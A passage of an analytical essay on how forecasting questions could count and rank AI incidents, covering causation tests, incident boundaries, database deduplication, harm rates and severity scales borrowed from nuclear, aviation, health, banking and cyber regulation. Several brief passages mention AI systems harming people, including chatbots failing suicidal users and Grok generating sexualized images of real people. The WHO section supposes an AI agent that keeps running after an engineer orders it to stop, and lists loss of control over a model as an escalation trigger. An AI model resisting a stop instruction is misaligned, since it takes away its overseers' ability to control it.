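In the suicide case, the but-for test depends on whether the man would otherwise have lived, which nobody can know. Researchers might be better able to estimate chatbots' effect by comparing large groups. Suppose 60 out of 100,000 vulnerable chatbot users kill themselves in a year, compared with 50 out of 100,000 otherwise similar people who don't use chatbots. If the chatbots prevented no suicides, they caused ten deaths. But each death has only a one in six chance of being one of those ten, so a resolver who judged each death separately by what was more likely than not would conclude that chatbots caused none of them.

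The Manifold author would count a military strike that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual control. The officer intended to hit the building but not a school, so it's unclear whether the strike counts as intended. Under Carlini's rule, the officer would probably be to blame, since approving a target is much like signing off on a bridge, though in both cases a one-minute approval may involve little review.

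The fall in share prices passes the but-for test easily, even though the AI worked well. The competitors' shareholders lost money because customers could now get something similar for less. The Manifold question generally excludes swings in the stock market, including a temporary crash that an AI system causes. This seems sensible, but the problem is mostly whether a fall in share prices counts as harm, so a rule that a loss of market value isn't damage would exclude such falls more reliably than any causal test.

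### "Known" and "potential" causes

People often have to classify incidents for databases before anyone has established the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which the AI Incident Database hosts. Coders record what the AI system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used, and what technical fault made it misbehave. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" to show how confident they are in it.

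Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian at dusk. The company confirms that the robot steers by camera, so the coder can mark that technology as known. The coder suspects that the training data contained too few pictures taken at dusk, but has no proof, and marks this fault as potential. If the company later publishes an investigation, the coder can change the label to known or remove it.

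A forecasting question could use similar labels for AI's part in an event. If AI was the known cause of four fatal accidents and a potential cause of six others, the count is four or ten, depending on which labels the question includes. If there is a 50% chance that AI caused each of the six, the expected count is seven. But coders may disagree about what "potential" means as widely as Kent's colleagues did about "serious possibility". A yes/no question could require AI to be the known cause by a fixed date, and resolve as Ambiguous if AI is still only a potential cause then.

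The existing labels can't yet be used to judge how far AI caused an incident. They record how confident a coder is about a system's goal, technology or technical fault, and a coder can know all about a robotaxi's software without knowing whether it caused a crash. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the whole database, so a count based on them would miss every incident that coders haven't labeled.

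### When AI is part of everything

The but-for test works best while AI is rare. Suppose a gas plant explodes in 2035 and kills 120 people. By then, AI systems might have scheduled the maintenance, written some of the control software, and chosen the supplier of a seal that failed. Without any one of these systems, the plant would have been in a slightly different state that day and might not have exploded. So each system might pass the but-for test, even if all three performed as well as any human would have.

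Suppose the world has 40 accidents a year that each kill at least 100 people, and that AI is a but-for cause of 5% of them now and 90% in the future. The number AI causes would rise from 2 to 36 a year, even if AI didn't make anything more dangerous. If AI made the world safer and halved the total to 20, the number it causes would still rise to 18. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict many more AI disasters mostly by predicting that people would use AI.

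Adding "substantial", as FRI did, excludes trivial uses but leaves the resolver to judge what counts as substantial. An AI that schedules all of a gas plant's maintenance has a substantial job, whether or not it had much to do with the explosion. Requiring a malfunction would help more, because the resolver could ignore any system that worked as intended. But this would also exclude deliberate attacks, which could be among the worst AI incidents.

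A better remedy for accidents is to compare the AI with whatever would have done the job in its place. The Manifold question applies this test to military strikes, based on whether the strike would have happened under manual control. AI did not cause the explosion if a human scheduler would have set the same maintenance dates. It did cause the explosion if it skipped an inspection that any competent scheduler would have ordered and that would have found the bad seal. A forecast question has to specify a competent human, because otherwise an AI's mistake might not count whenever a careless human could have made it too.

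This comparison will get harder over time. By 2050, there may be no human schedulers left, and some AI systems will do things that no human ever did, such as adjusting a million home batteries every second. Question writers could instead compare the AI with the technology of a fixed date, as FRI's adversarial collaboration did when it asked whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI developments after 2022. This keeps old autopilots and spam filters from counting, but a resolver in 2050 would struggle to imagine a power grid running on 2022 software. Both comparisons are therefore more useful for forecasts about the next ten years than for those about the end of the century.

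Attacks need a different comparison, because the attacker would still be there without the AI. The resolver has to ask whether this attacker could have done similar damage without AI, which depends on the attacker's skills and money.

Forecasters could also ask separate questions about malfunctions, attacks, and AI mistakes that a human approved. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts causes by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. With separate questions, Carlini would not have had to decide whether to count the second bridge, because its collapse would have gone under mistakes that a human approved. But each question would cover fewer events, and some cases would still not fit neatly into one group, such as when a criminal tells an AI agent to steal data and the agent shuts down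 a hospital by mistake.

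## Where one incident ends and another begins

Once a resolver has decided which deaths AI caused, they still have to decide which deaths belong to the same incident. That decision can change how a question resolves. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents" that killed at least 1,000 people, with a deployed AI system as a primary cause. In December 2025, a user asked about a large fleet of self-driving cars that was safer than human drivers but still killed someone occasionally, and the creator said those deaths would count once they added up to 1,000.

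Suppose a company launches a fleet of driverless taxis at the start of 2027, and the cars kill 120 people a year, half as many as human drivers would have killed over the same distance. By the end of 2035 the fleet has killed 1,080 people, so the question resolves Yes if a credible report blames the AI. If each crash counted as a separate incident, the largest might have killed five people, and the question would resolve No. A forecaster who foresaw all of this but thought the question was about a single disaster might have said 2%, and would get a Brier score of 0.96 if it resolved Yes.

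When deaths add up without limit, the answer also depends more on the deadline than on how dangerous the cars are. At 120 deaths a year, the fleet passes 1,000 in its ninth year. A fleet ten times safer would also pass 1,000, after 83 years.

The ruling also affects deaths that don't involve cars. Another user thought AI weapons were likely to kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. If unrelated taxi crashes form a linked chain, then the separate strikes of one war surely do too. Suicides among chatbot users are less clear. A total of 1,000 might count only if an investigation tied that death toll to one system, because the question otherwise excludes diffuse, long-term effects.

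### Four ways to draw the boundary

Question writers can group harms by time, by cause, by system or by episode. To compare these rules, suppose the taxi fleet kills eight people in its worst three days. Suppose also that a faulty update causes 14 deaths in nine days before the company withdraws it, and that 36 of the 120 deaths each year happen because the cars fail to detect pedestrians in the dark.

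| What counts as one incident | Most deaths in one incident |
|---|---|
| One crash | 5 |
| All deaths within three days | 8 |
| One continuous episode, such as the faulty update | 14 |
| Deaths with the same cause within six months | 18 |
| All deaths from the same system by the end of 2035 | 1,080 |

**A time window** is the easiest rule to apply. Carlini's question about deaths and damage uses a three-day window, which suits explosions and blackouts. But a short window splits a slow disaster into several incidents, such as when a hospital AI system kills 40 patients over several months. It can also combine two unrelated crashes that happen on the same weekend.

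**A shared cause** can make several minor computer failures count as one major incident under EU rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires these firms to report major incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the conditions for combining minor ones. The failures must have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for this every month, although the smallest are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. If a bank's payment app fails five times for half an hour because of the same faulty server, the bank may have to report the failures as one major incident.

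The word "apparent" lets firms group failures before they finish investigating. But the rule doesn't specify how general a root cause can be, which could change which AI failures count as one incident. "The cars fail to see pedestrians in the dark" covers 18 deaths in six months, while "the cars misjudge their surroundings" might cover nearly all 60. The rule is also unclear about a fault that recurs every five months for years. Each failure is within six months of the last, so they could count as one long incident or several short ones. A forecasting question would have to settle both points.

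The Manifold ruling relied on the **one system** rule. This rule is simple to apply while the software stays the same, but companies update their models often, and many products may run on the same model. A resolver would need to know whether the company's taxis in 2035 are still the system it launched in 2027.

Counting **one continuous episode** as one incident matches how people usually talk about events. This works well for the faulty update, which has a clear beginning and end, but less well for harm that pauses. If the company withdraws the update and accidentally reinstalls it a month later, the new deaths could belong to the first episode or start a second.

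For questions about disasters, DORA's combination of a cause and a time limit seems better than either alone. The cause excludes coincidences, and the time limit keeps deaths that accumulate slowly from eventually passing any threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI laws have no such rule. California's SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents together, and the EU AI Act mentions that problems can spread at scale but doesn't explain how to detect the pattern.

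### How databases group their records

By 2022, the editors of the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that didn't fit their definition of an incident, and they expected AI systems to start producing more incidents than they could process. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, therefore proposed two more categories:

- **Issue:** an alleged harm by an AI system that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected.
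- **Variant:** an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

For example, researchers found that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software. McGregor and colleagues class this as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

The main example is facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none described a known misidentification, so they would be classed as issues. If the system then misidentified 500 people, the first case would be an incident and the other 499 would be variants of it. This saves the editors a lot of work, but it makes the number of incidents closer to a count of different failures than to a count of people harmed.

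The AI Incident Database's editors don't always group cases the same way. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. *Incident 1329* covers the whole affair in 29 reports, which run from the first news stories to a British lawmaker's lawsuit in July 2026. But images of one victim, Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had shot dead, have a separate entry, *Incident 1385*, though the editor's note there describes it as part of Incident 1329. The database also has a single entry for a collection of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

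The OECD's automated monitor has at least eight entries on the Grok affair, because new developments kept making news. The first, *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026), is dated January 3. *AI Chatbot Grok Banned and Investigated After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Images* (2026) later covered bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, and by February 10 the monitor had added *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026). A forecast of five such incidents in early 2026 would have been too low by the OECD's count and too high by the other database's.

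Researchers who combine databases have to undo this duplication. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about their risks. To get a list of incidents, they first merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, roughly as follows:

1. They joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article.
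2. For events that only the OECD monitor covered, a language model discarded those without actual harm or without a role for AI.
3. They put records into the same candidate cluster if the dates were within 45 days of each other and the titles and summaries used similar words.
4. The model divided each cluster into separate incidents, but could not merge two entries from the databases that human editors maintain.
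5. The model then checked doubtful pairs, including similar entries that human editors had kept apart and groups in different clusters that might be halves of one incident. If it judged a pair to be the same, they ran the check twice more and took the majority answer.

This left 9,001 incidents, 1,901 of which involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the event. Lawsuits, fines and investigations count as part of the original incident, so the Grok affair should appear once.

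The model was told to keep records separate when unsure, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, whereas missing a merge only leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for a database, but it would bias how forecasting questions resolve. A question about the number of incidents would tend to resolve too high. A question about whether any one incident killed 100 people would resolve No too often, because the model might record a disaster that killed 60 people in each of two cities as two incidents.

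The instructions also don't settle the taxi fleet case. The model should join records of "the same continuous episode by the same system and actor" but keep apart "separate occurrences of the same kind", and 120 deaths a year from one fleet could fit either description. It should also separate the same harm by different companies, so the same dangerous medical advice from five companies' chatbots would count as five incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 of the database's entries, found that some patterns of incidents are inherently ambiguous to index, so better instructions may not remove the problem.

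### Harms with no clear start or end

Some harms are hard to divide into incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild harms that continue across a large population, with no clear start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are the psychological effects of chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

The Grok affair is partly like this. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours and found that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Later counts suggest that this rate was below average, though Gomez and colleagues call it the peak. According to The New York Times (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, of which an estimated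 1.8 million to just over 3 million were sexualized. Even the lower estimate averages about 8,300 an hour.

The start of the Grok affair is fairly clear. Interest rose sharply after Elon Musk, who owns X, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on December 31, and Grok posted 14 times as many images in the following nine days as in the nine days before. The end is less clear. X restricted the tool in January, but OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still producing such images in February. Sexualized deepfakes also existed long before Grok and will probably outlast it, so we could treat the affair as a surge in an ongoing problem. A question writer could, for example, define the surge as starting when the daily number of images exceeds ten times the previous month's average and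 ending after 30 days below that level.

ChatGPT's effect on mental health has no such surge. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, which would make about 560,000 people. Gomez and colleagues describe roughly this group as also including people at risk of suicide, but OpenAI gave a separate figure of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million people, some of whom are also in the first group.

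These are counts of people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, and many of them would have been in distress anyway. We therefore don't know how many people ChatGPT harmed, or whether it helped more people than it harmed. The counts are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, 240,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

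Counting a standing condition as an incident makes forecasts of it worthless, because it is always happening, but excluding it could let harm to hundreds of thousands of people go unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a solution from finance, where banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in how common, severe or widespread the harm is would trigger the alarm. For instance, a regulator could treat a share of 0.07% as normal and investigate if it stayed above 0.1% for four weeks.

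This would give forecasters a clear event to predict, but it has drawbacks. A harm that was already terrible when measurement began would never trigger the alarm if it stayed steady. If the number of ChatGPT users doubled and the share remained at 0.07%, twice as many people would be affected without any alarm. Companies also measure different things in different ways, so Gomez and colleagues want agreed categories and continuous monitoring before anyone sets a tolerance. Otherwise each company would in effect choose its own baseline. OpenAI says its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, so a forecaster could also lose points because the company had improved its detector.

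### Why more incidents may not mean more danger

Even with perfect boundaries, the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured for example by the number of users or miles driven. Suppose that in one year the use of medical chatbots triples, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice the share of harms. The number of reported harms then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though each conversation has become safer.

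*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks how well media-based counts reflect what happens on the road. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions and the miles they drive. Each month between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports, while the AI Incident Database recorded no more than four self-driving incidents. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for reporting delays didn't raise it much.

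Some of the mismatch arises because companies have to report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the database can't track collisions in general than that it misses serious ones. The researchers also found that the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles fell. They attribute the volume of incidents to growing use, but the fall in the rate was small enough to be due to chance.

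### What a precise question does to the count

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a question format called SORT, which separates exposure from harm. It stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. The questions take the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the taxi fleet, we could ask, "Among trips that the company's driverless taxis make in a city, how many end in a death per year?"

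Their main example is about self-harm. The subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The researchers compared 2024 with 2025 and got very different numbers depending on the source:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
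|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Harms in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The 12 entries for 2025 show why the number of entries is a poor guide to harm. Six were about individual people, and three were about safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three were general reports: a warning from the American Psychological Association, OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The last two account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Whether a forecast of 10,000 harms was correct could have depended on whether an editor gave OpenAI's statement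 its own entry.

Mengesha and colleagues derived the estimates in the last row from several public figures. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, adjusted it for other chatbots and the share of users in the US, and applied OpenAI's 0.15% rate for suicidal planning. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then assumed that chatbots responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% during August and September, and 8% from October.

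The harmful share of conversations fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. The researchers label this trend "Mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, "Mitigating" had a weight of 59%, "Escalating" had 10%, and cases where they could not classify the trend had 32%.

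The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it chose because its models were likely to fail them, and the company says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If chatbots responded badly in only 6% of ordinary conversations in 2024, the total for that year would be 240,000. The trend is more reliable than the totals, since an error that is the same in both years cancels out, but newer models may have improved more on the tests than in ordinary use.

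Mengesha and colleagues note that harm can be large and growing even when its trend is labeled "Mitigating". Comparing two whole years can also miss a surge that starts and ends within one of them. Most of the Grok surge might have fallen within a single year if it had begun in March.

### Forecasting a rate instead of an event

Forecasters could avoid the boundary problem by predicting a rate. If the taxi fleet drives 20 billion miles a year and kills 120 people, its rate is six deaths per billion miles, whether those deaths count as one incident or 120. If the fleet then doubles its distance and kills 180 people, deaths have risen by half, but the rate has fallen to 4.5 because the cars have become safer. A question about the rate would also resolve every year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes much sooner than if they had to wait for a disaster.

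Calculating a rate requires reliable exposure figures, which usually only companies have, though California's mileage reports are an exception. A chatbot company could lower its reported rate of harm per conversation by counting each long conversation as two. Rates also vary by chance, especially when harm is rare. If the fleet's deaths are independent and average 120 a year, the yearly total will typically differ from that average by about 11, so one year of data could not reveal a 5% improvement in safety.

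There may be no usable rate for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't classify either trend, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. An event question can still be scored, since that requires evidence only of the attack that succeeded.

A more basic objection is that a rate is the same whether deaths are scattered or concentrated. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance for ten years. One kills 120 people every year in separate crashes. The other kills nobody for nine years, then a faulty update kills 1,200 people in one afternoon. Their ten-year rates are identical, but only the second would overwhelm hospitals and shut down a city's roads. Before the tenth year, the second fleet's rate would have been zero, so anyone relying on past rates would have thought it perfectly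 safe. People who warn about AI disasters mostly worry about the second kind of fleet, so a forecast of the rate can't replace a question about the event.

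## How other industries rank the severity of accidents

Anyone who forecasts a disaster, and not just a rate, needs a way to rank events by how bad they are. Other industries have worked on this for decades. Five of their systems are useful comparisons:

- **INES**, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale
- **Annex 13**, the part of the international civil aviation convention that deals with accidents
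- **the International Health Regulations**, under which countries notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of outbreaks
- **DORA**, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms
- **the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC)**, a British non-profit that rates cyber events

| System | What decides the level | Who assigns it | How soon | Can it change? | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INES | Radioactive release, doses, and failed barriers or safety measures | The country concerned | Within 24 hours if possible | Yes, from provisional to final | Level 3 at most |
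| Annex 13 | Death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of the aircraft | The investigating country | First report in 30 days, final report in 12 months | Yes, if new evidence appears | A class of their own |
| WHO rules | The disease, or the answers to four questions | The affected country | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Yes, as the country sends updates | The risk of spread can be enough |
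| DORA | Clients, duration, countries, cost and other criteria | The firm | Within 24 hours of noticing the failure | Yes, the firm can reclassify it | Firms may report serious threats |
| CMC | Financial loss and number of organizations affected | A committee of experts | 30 days is the aim | Yes, estimates can change | Not rated |

None of the five relies mainly on a count of deaths, which is the measure most people would think of first.

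### The nuclear scale

After several nuclear accidents attracted international attention in the 1980s, governments wanted a consistent way to tell the public how serious each one was. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) classifies Levels 1 to 3 as "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 as "accidents". The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania is Level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation is Level 4.

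To rate an event, officials consider three things:

1. **People and the environment.** For the largest accidents, officials estimate how much radioactive material escaped and convert it to an equivalent amount of one isotope, iodine-131. For smaller events, they use the doses people received and the number of people exposed.
2. **Barriers and controls.** A reactor core can melt without harming anyone if the building around it holds. Officials rate the damage anyway, because it makes harm outside the site more likely.
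3. **Defence in depth.** This means having several safety measures, so that if one fails another prevents the accident. Officials rate how badly the measures failed, even if nothing escaped.

An event's overall rating is the highest of its three ratings. The IAEA rates large accidents by the amount of radioactive material released because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe.

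INES uses the third rating for near misses. This rating can't exceed Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only if the event could have become an accident of Level 5 or above had every safety measure failed. The maximum is lower for events such as losing a small medical radiation source. Within these limits, officials can add a level if the event reveals a wider problem, such as bad procedures or one fault that disables several safety measures.

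The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) doesn't apply to military activities or malicious acts. If terrorists blew up a reactor, the disaster would have no INES level, however much radiation escaped. An AI scale with the same exclusion would leave out every deliberate attack.

Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is voluntary, and each country rates its own events. The IAEA asks countries to report events rated Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, using a provisional rating if they don't yet know enough for a final one.

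The Fukushima accident shows how much a provisional rating can change. After an earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011 cut off power to the plant's cooling systems, Japan's nuclear regulator first rated the accident Level 4. It raised the rating to Level 5 on March 18 and to Level 7 on April 12, based on new estimates of the release. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that the accident would be rated Level 7. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.01 if the question resolved No based on the March 31 rating, but 0.81 if it resolved Yes based on the April 30 rating, even though most of the radioactive material had escaped by the end of March. A forecasting question that relies on a severity scale should therefore specify which rating counts, and as of what date.

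### INES as a measure of magnitude

INES resembles an earthquake scale, but the encyclopedia article *International Nuclear Event Scale* describes the severity of a nuclear accident as "more subject to interpretation" than that of an earthquake, which scientists can measure.

One weakness of INES is that its top level, Level 7, has no upper limit. It covers any release equivalent to at least several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a unit of radioactivity). Japanese authorities estimated in April 2011 that Fukushima had released between 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, while the usual figure for Chernobyl is about 5.2 million. INES rates both accidents at Level 7. If Level 7 started at 50,000 terabecquerels and the scale continued in tenfold steps, Fukushima would be at Level 7 or 8 and Chernobyl at Level 9, because Level 8 would start at 500,000 and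 Level 9 at 5 million.

The levels also combine actual and potential harm, so a core meltdown that kills nobody can rank above an event that kills one person. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 because the reactor core was badly damaged, although little radiation escaped. An accident in which an abandoned radioactive source kills several people can also be rated Level 5.

The IAEA's manual responds to such criticism by describing INES as "a communication tool". Its main purpose is to help experts, journalists and the public understand each other, and the manual advises against using it to compare the safety of facilities or countries. The designers only aimed for tenfold steps between levels, and they particularly wanted to keep smaller accidents clearly separate from Chernobyl.

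This is a reasonable defense of a scale that officials have to apply within a day, when they may know that the core has melted but not how many people will get sick. But it doesn't help forecasters predict how large an accident will be. For that, a question about the amount of radioactive material released would be better than one about Level 7.

### Accidents and near-accidents in aviation

Aviation has a simpler system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines an accident in Annex 13 as an event during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. A serious incident is one in which "an accident nearly occurred", according to *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI). The two differ only in the result, so the same mistakes count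 as a serious incident if two airliners miss each other by a few meters and as an accident if they collide.

The British government's *Definition of aircraft accident and serious incident* instead requires "a high probability of an accident". This could be harder to apply afterwards, because investigators who agree on how close two airliners came can still disagree about how likely they were to collide.

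The British page also defines serious injury, which includes a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that starts within seven days of the injury, and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose. This is much more precise than the European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents, which could count almost any hospital stay. But it puts turbulence that breaks one passenger's ankle in the same category, "accident", as a crash that kills 300. Annex 13 mainly determines what to investigate, so it doesn't need a higher level.

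ICAO counts an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days of the accident. The limit is "for statistical uniformity only", according to the annex as quoted by the aviation safety site SKYbrary. Without a limit, countries might disagree about whether to count a passenger who died after three months in the hospital.

A similar time limit could decide how an AI forecast resolves. Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant releases toxic gas, which kills 92 people within 30 days and another 11 over the following six months. A question with a threshold of 100 deaths would resolve No under the 30-day rule and Yes under a one-year rule. Thirty days is enough for most plane crashes, but it would exclude nearly all cancer deaths from a radiation leak. A question writer could allow a year for accidents involving chemicals or disease, but forecasters would then have to wait longer for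 the answer.

The country where an accident or serious incident happens normally appoints an investigator-in-charge, and other countries with a stake, such as the one where the aircraft was built, can take part. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, investigators issue a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days and should publish the final report within 12 months. If the final report is late, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary. Anyone scoring a question about a crash in December 2029 might therefore have no official cause to rely on until 2031.

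Gomez and colleagues note that Annex 13 requires no-blame investigations of near misses. This gives pilots and airlines less reason to hide mistakes. Investigators also don't have to decide who was at fault, which was the hardest part of Carlini's rule about the two bridges.

### Diseases that always count

The WHO's rules require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, because by the time an outbreak has killed many people, it may be too late to contain it. Gomez and colleagues list smallpox, SARS and new types of influenza that spread among people, and the rules also include polio caused by the wild virus.

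For most other events, health officials in the affected country answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of these questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Five cases of an unknown lung disease near a large airport could qualify because they are unusual and could spread abroad, even if all five patients recover. The country then keeps the WHO informed as it learns more. The WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee, whether the event is an international emergency.

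"Serious" and "significant" leave room for judgment, so two health ministries could answer the questions differently, as could two people resolving a forecast. A question about whether the director-general will declare an emergency is much easier to resolve because the WHO announces the declaration publicly, but the answer depends partly on how cautious the director-general is.

Gomez and colleagues propose a list of AI events that officials would escalate immediately, even if no one had been harmed. The list consists of AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They think this rule makes sense when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a company might notice that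 its chatbot has helped someone make a nerve agent, but would not know what that person did next.

They tried their full set of criteria, which includes this list, on ten cases. A state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI triggered immediate escalation, while an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not reach even the lower "alert" level. Anyone using the list in a forecasting question would have to specify how much AI help counts and how strong the evidence of that help must be.

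The WHO's list works because a laboratory can test a sample for smallpox. A stolen model may leave similarly clear evidence, such as a copy of the weights on a public website. But no test can show whether a developer has lost control. If an AI agent keeps running for an hour after an engineer tells it to stop, it may have resisted the instruction or never received it.

### Thresholds for financial firms

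DORA, whose rule for combining small failures could help to define a single incident, also sets thresholds for when a computer failure is "major". The table shows some of them, mostly as listed by Gomez and colleagues and *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide to the rules:

| What is measured | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
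| Other financial firms | More than 30% of those that depend on the service |
| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime if the service supports a critical function |
| Countries | At least two EU countries |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

The failure must affect a critical service and usually has to meet at least two of the thresholds. Suppose a bank's payment app fails for 30 hours, affecting 4% of its clients and costing €150,000. This is a major incident because it meets the thresholds for duration and cost. If engineers fix the app after one hour and nothing else changes, it isn't a major incident because it meets only the cost threshold. A successful hack that could lead to data losses can be enough by itself.

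A bank reaches the client threshold when more than 10% of its clients, or more than 100,000 of them, lose access. A bank with 2,000 clients reaches it at 201, while a bank with 20 million reaches it at 100,001, which is only 0.5% of the total. This seems sensible for regulators, who care both about a small bank failing most of its clients and about large numbers of people being unable to pay their bills. For forecasters, it means that "major" covers events of very different sizes.

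Gomez and colleagues like DORA's approach because firms can measure all of these things. They contrast it with the EU AI Act's vague "serious harm" and with the high thresholds in California's SB 53, which would exclude a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people. But a forecasting question about disasters needs high thresholds, because an outage that costs €100,000 is an ordinary event for a large bank. DORA's method of combining several measurements is therefore more useful for such a question than its specific thresholds.

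The firm itself decides whether the failure was major. If it was, the firm must send a first notice within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of noticing the failure. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report about a month after the update. The firm can withdraw the "major" label if it turns out to be wrong. Firms can also choose to report significant cyber threats that haven't caused a failure.

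It makes sense for a bank to classify its own failures, because it knows how many clients couldn't log in. An AI company is less able to do this, because it may know that a faulty update gave 100,000 users the wrong medical advice, but not how many followed the advice or became ill.

### A hurricane scale for cyber events

Insurers set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) because they struggled to write contracts that covered ordinary cyberattacks but not very large ones. The CMC began rating events publicly in February 2025, on a scale modeled on the one for hurricanes. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) explains that an insurer could exclude, say, Category 5 events instead of relying on pages of legal language.

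The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) categorizes cyber events by the financial loss in the UK and the number of organizations there that lost at least £1,000. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reports that an event is in Category 5 if it costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organizations. The CMC rates only events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organizations and leave enough data to assess, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*.

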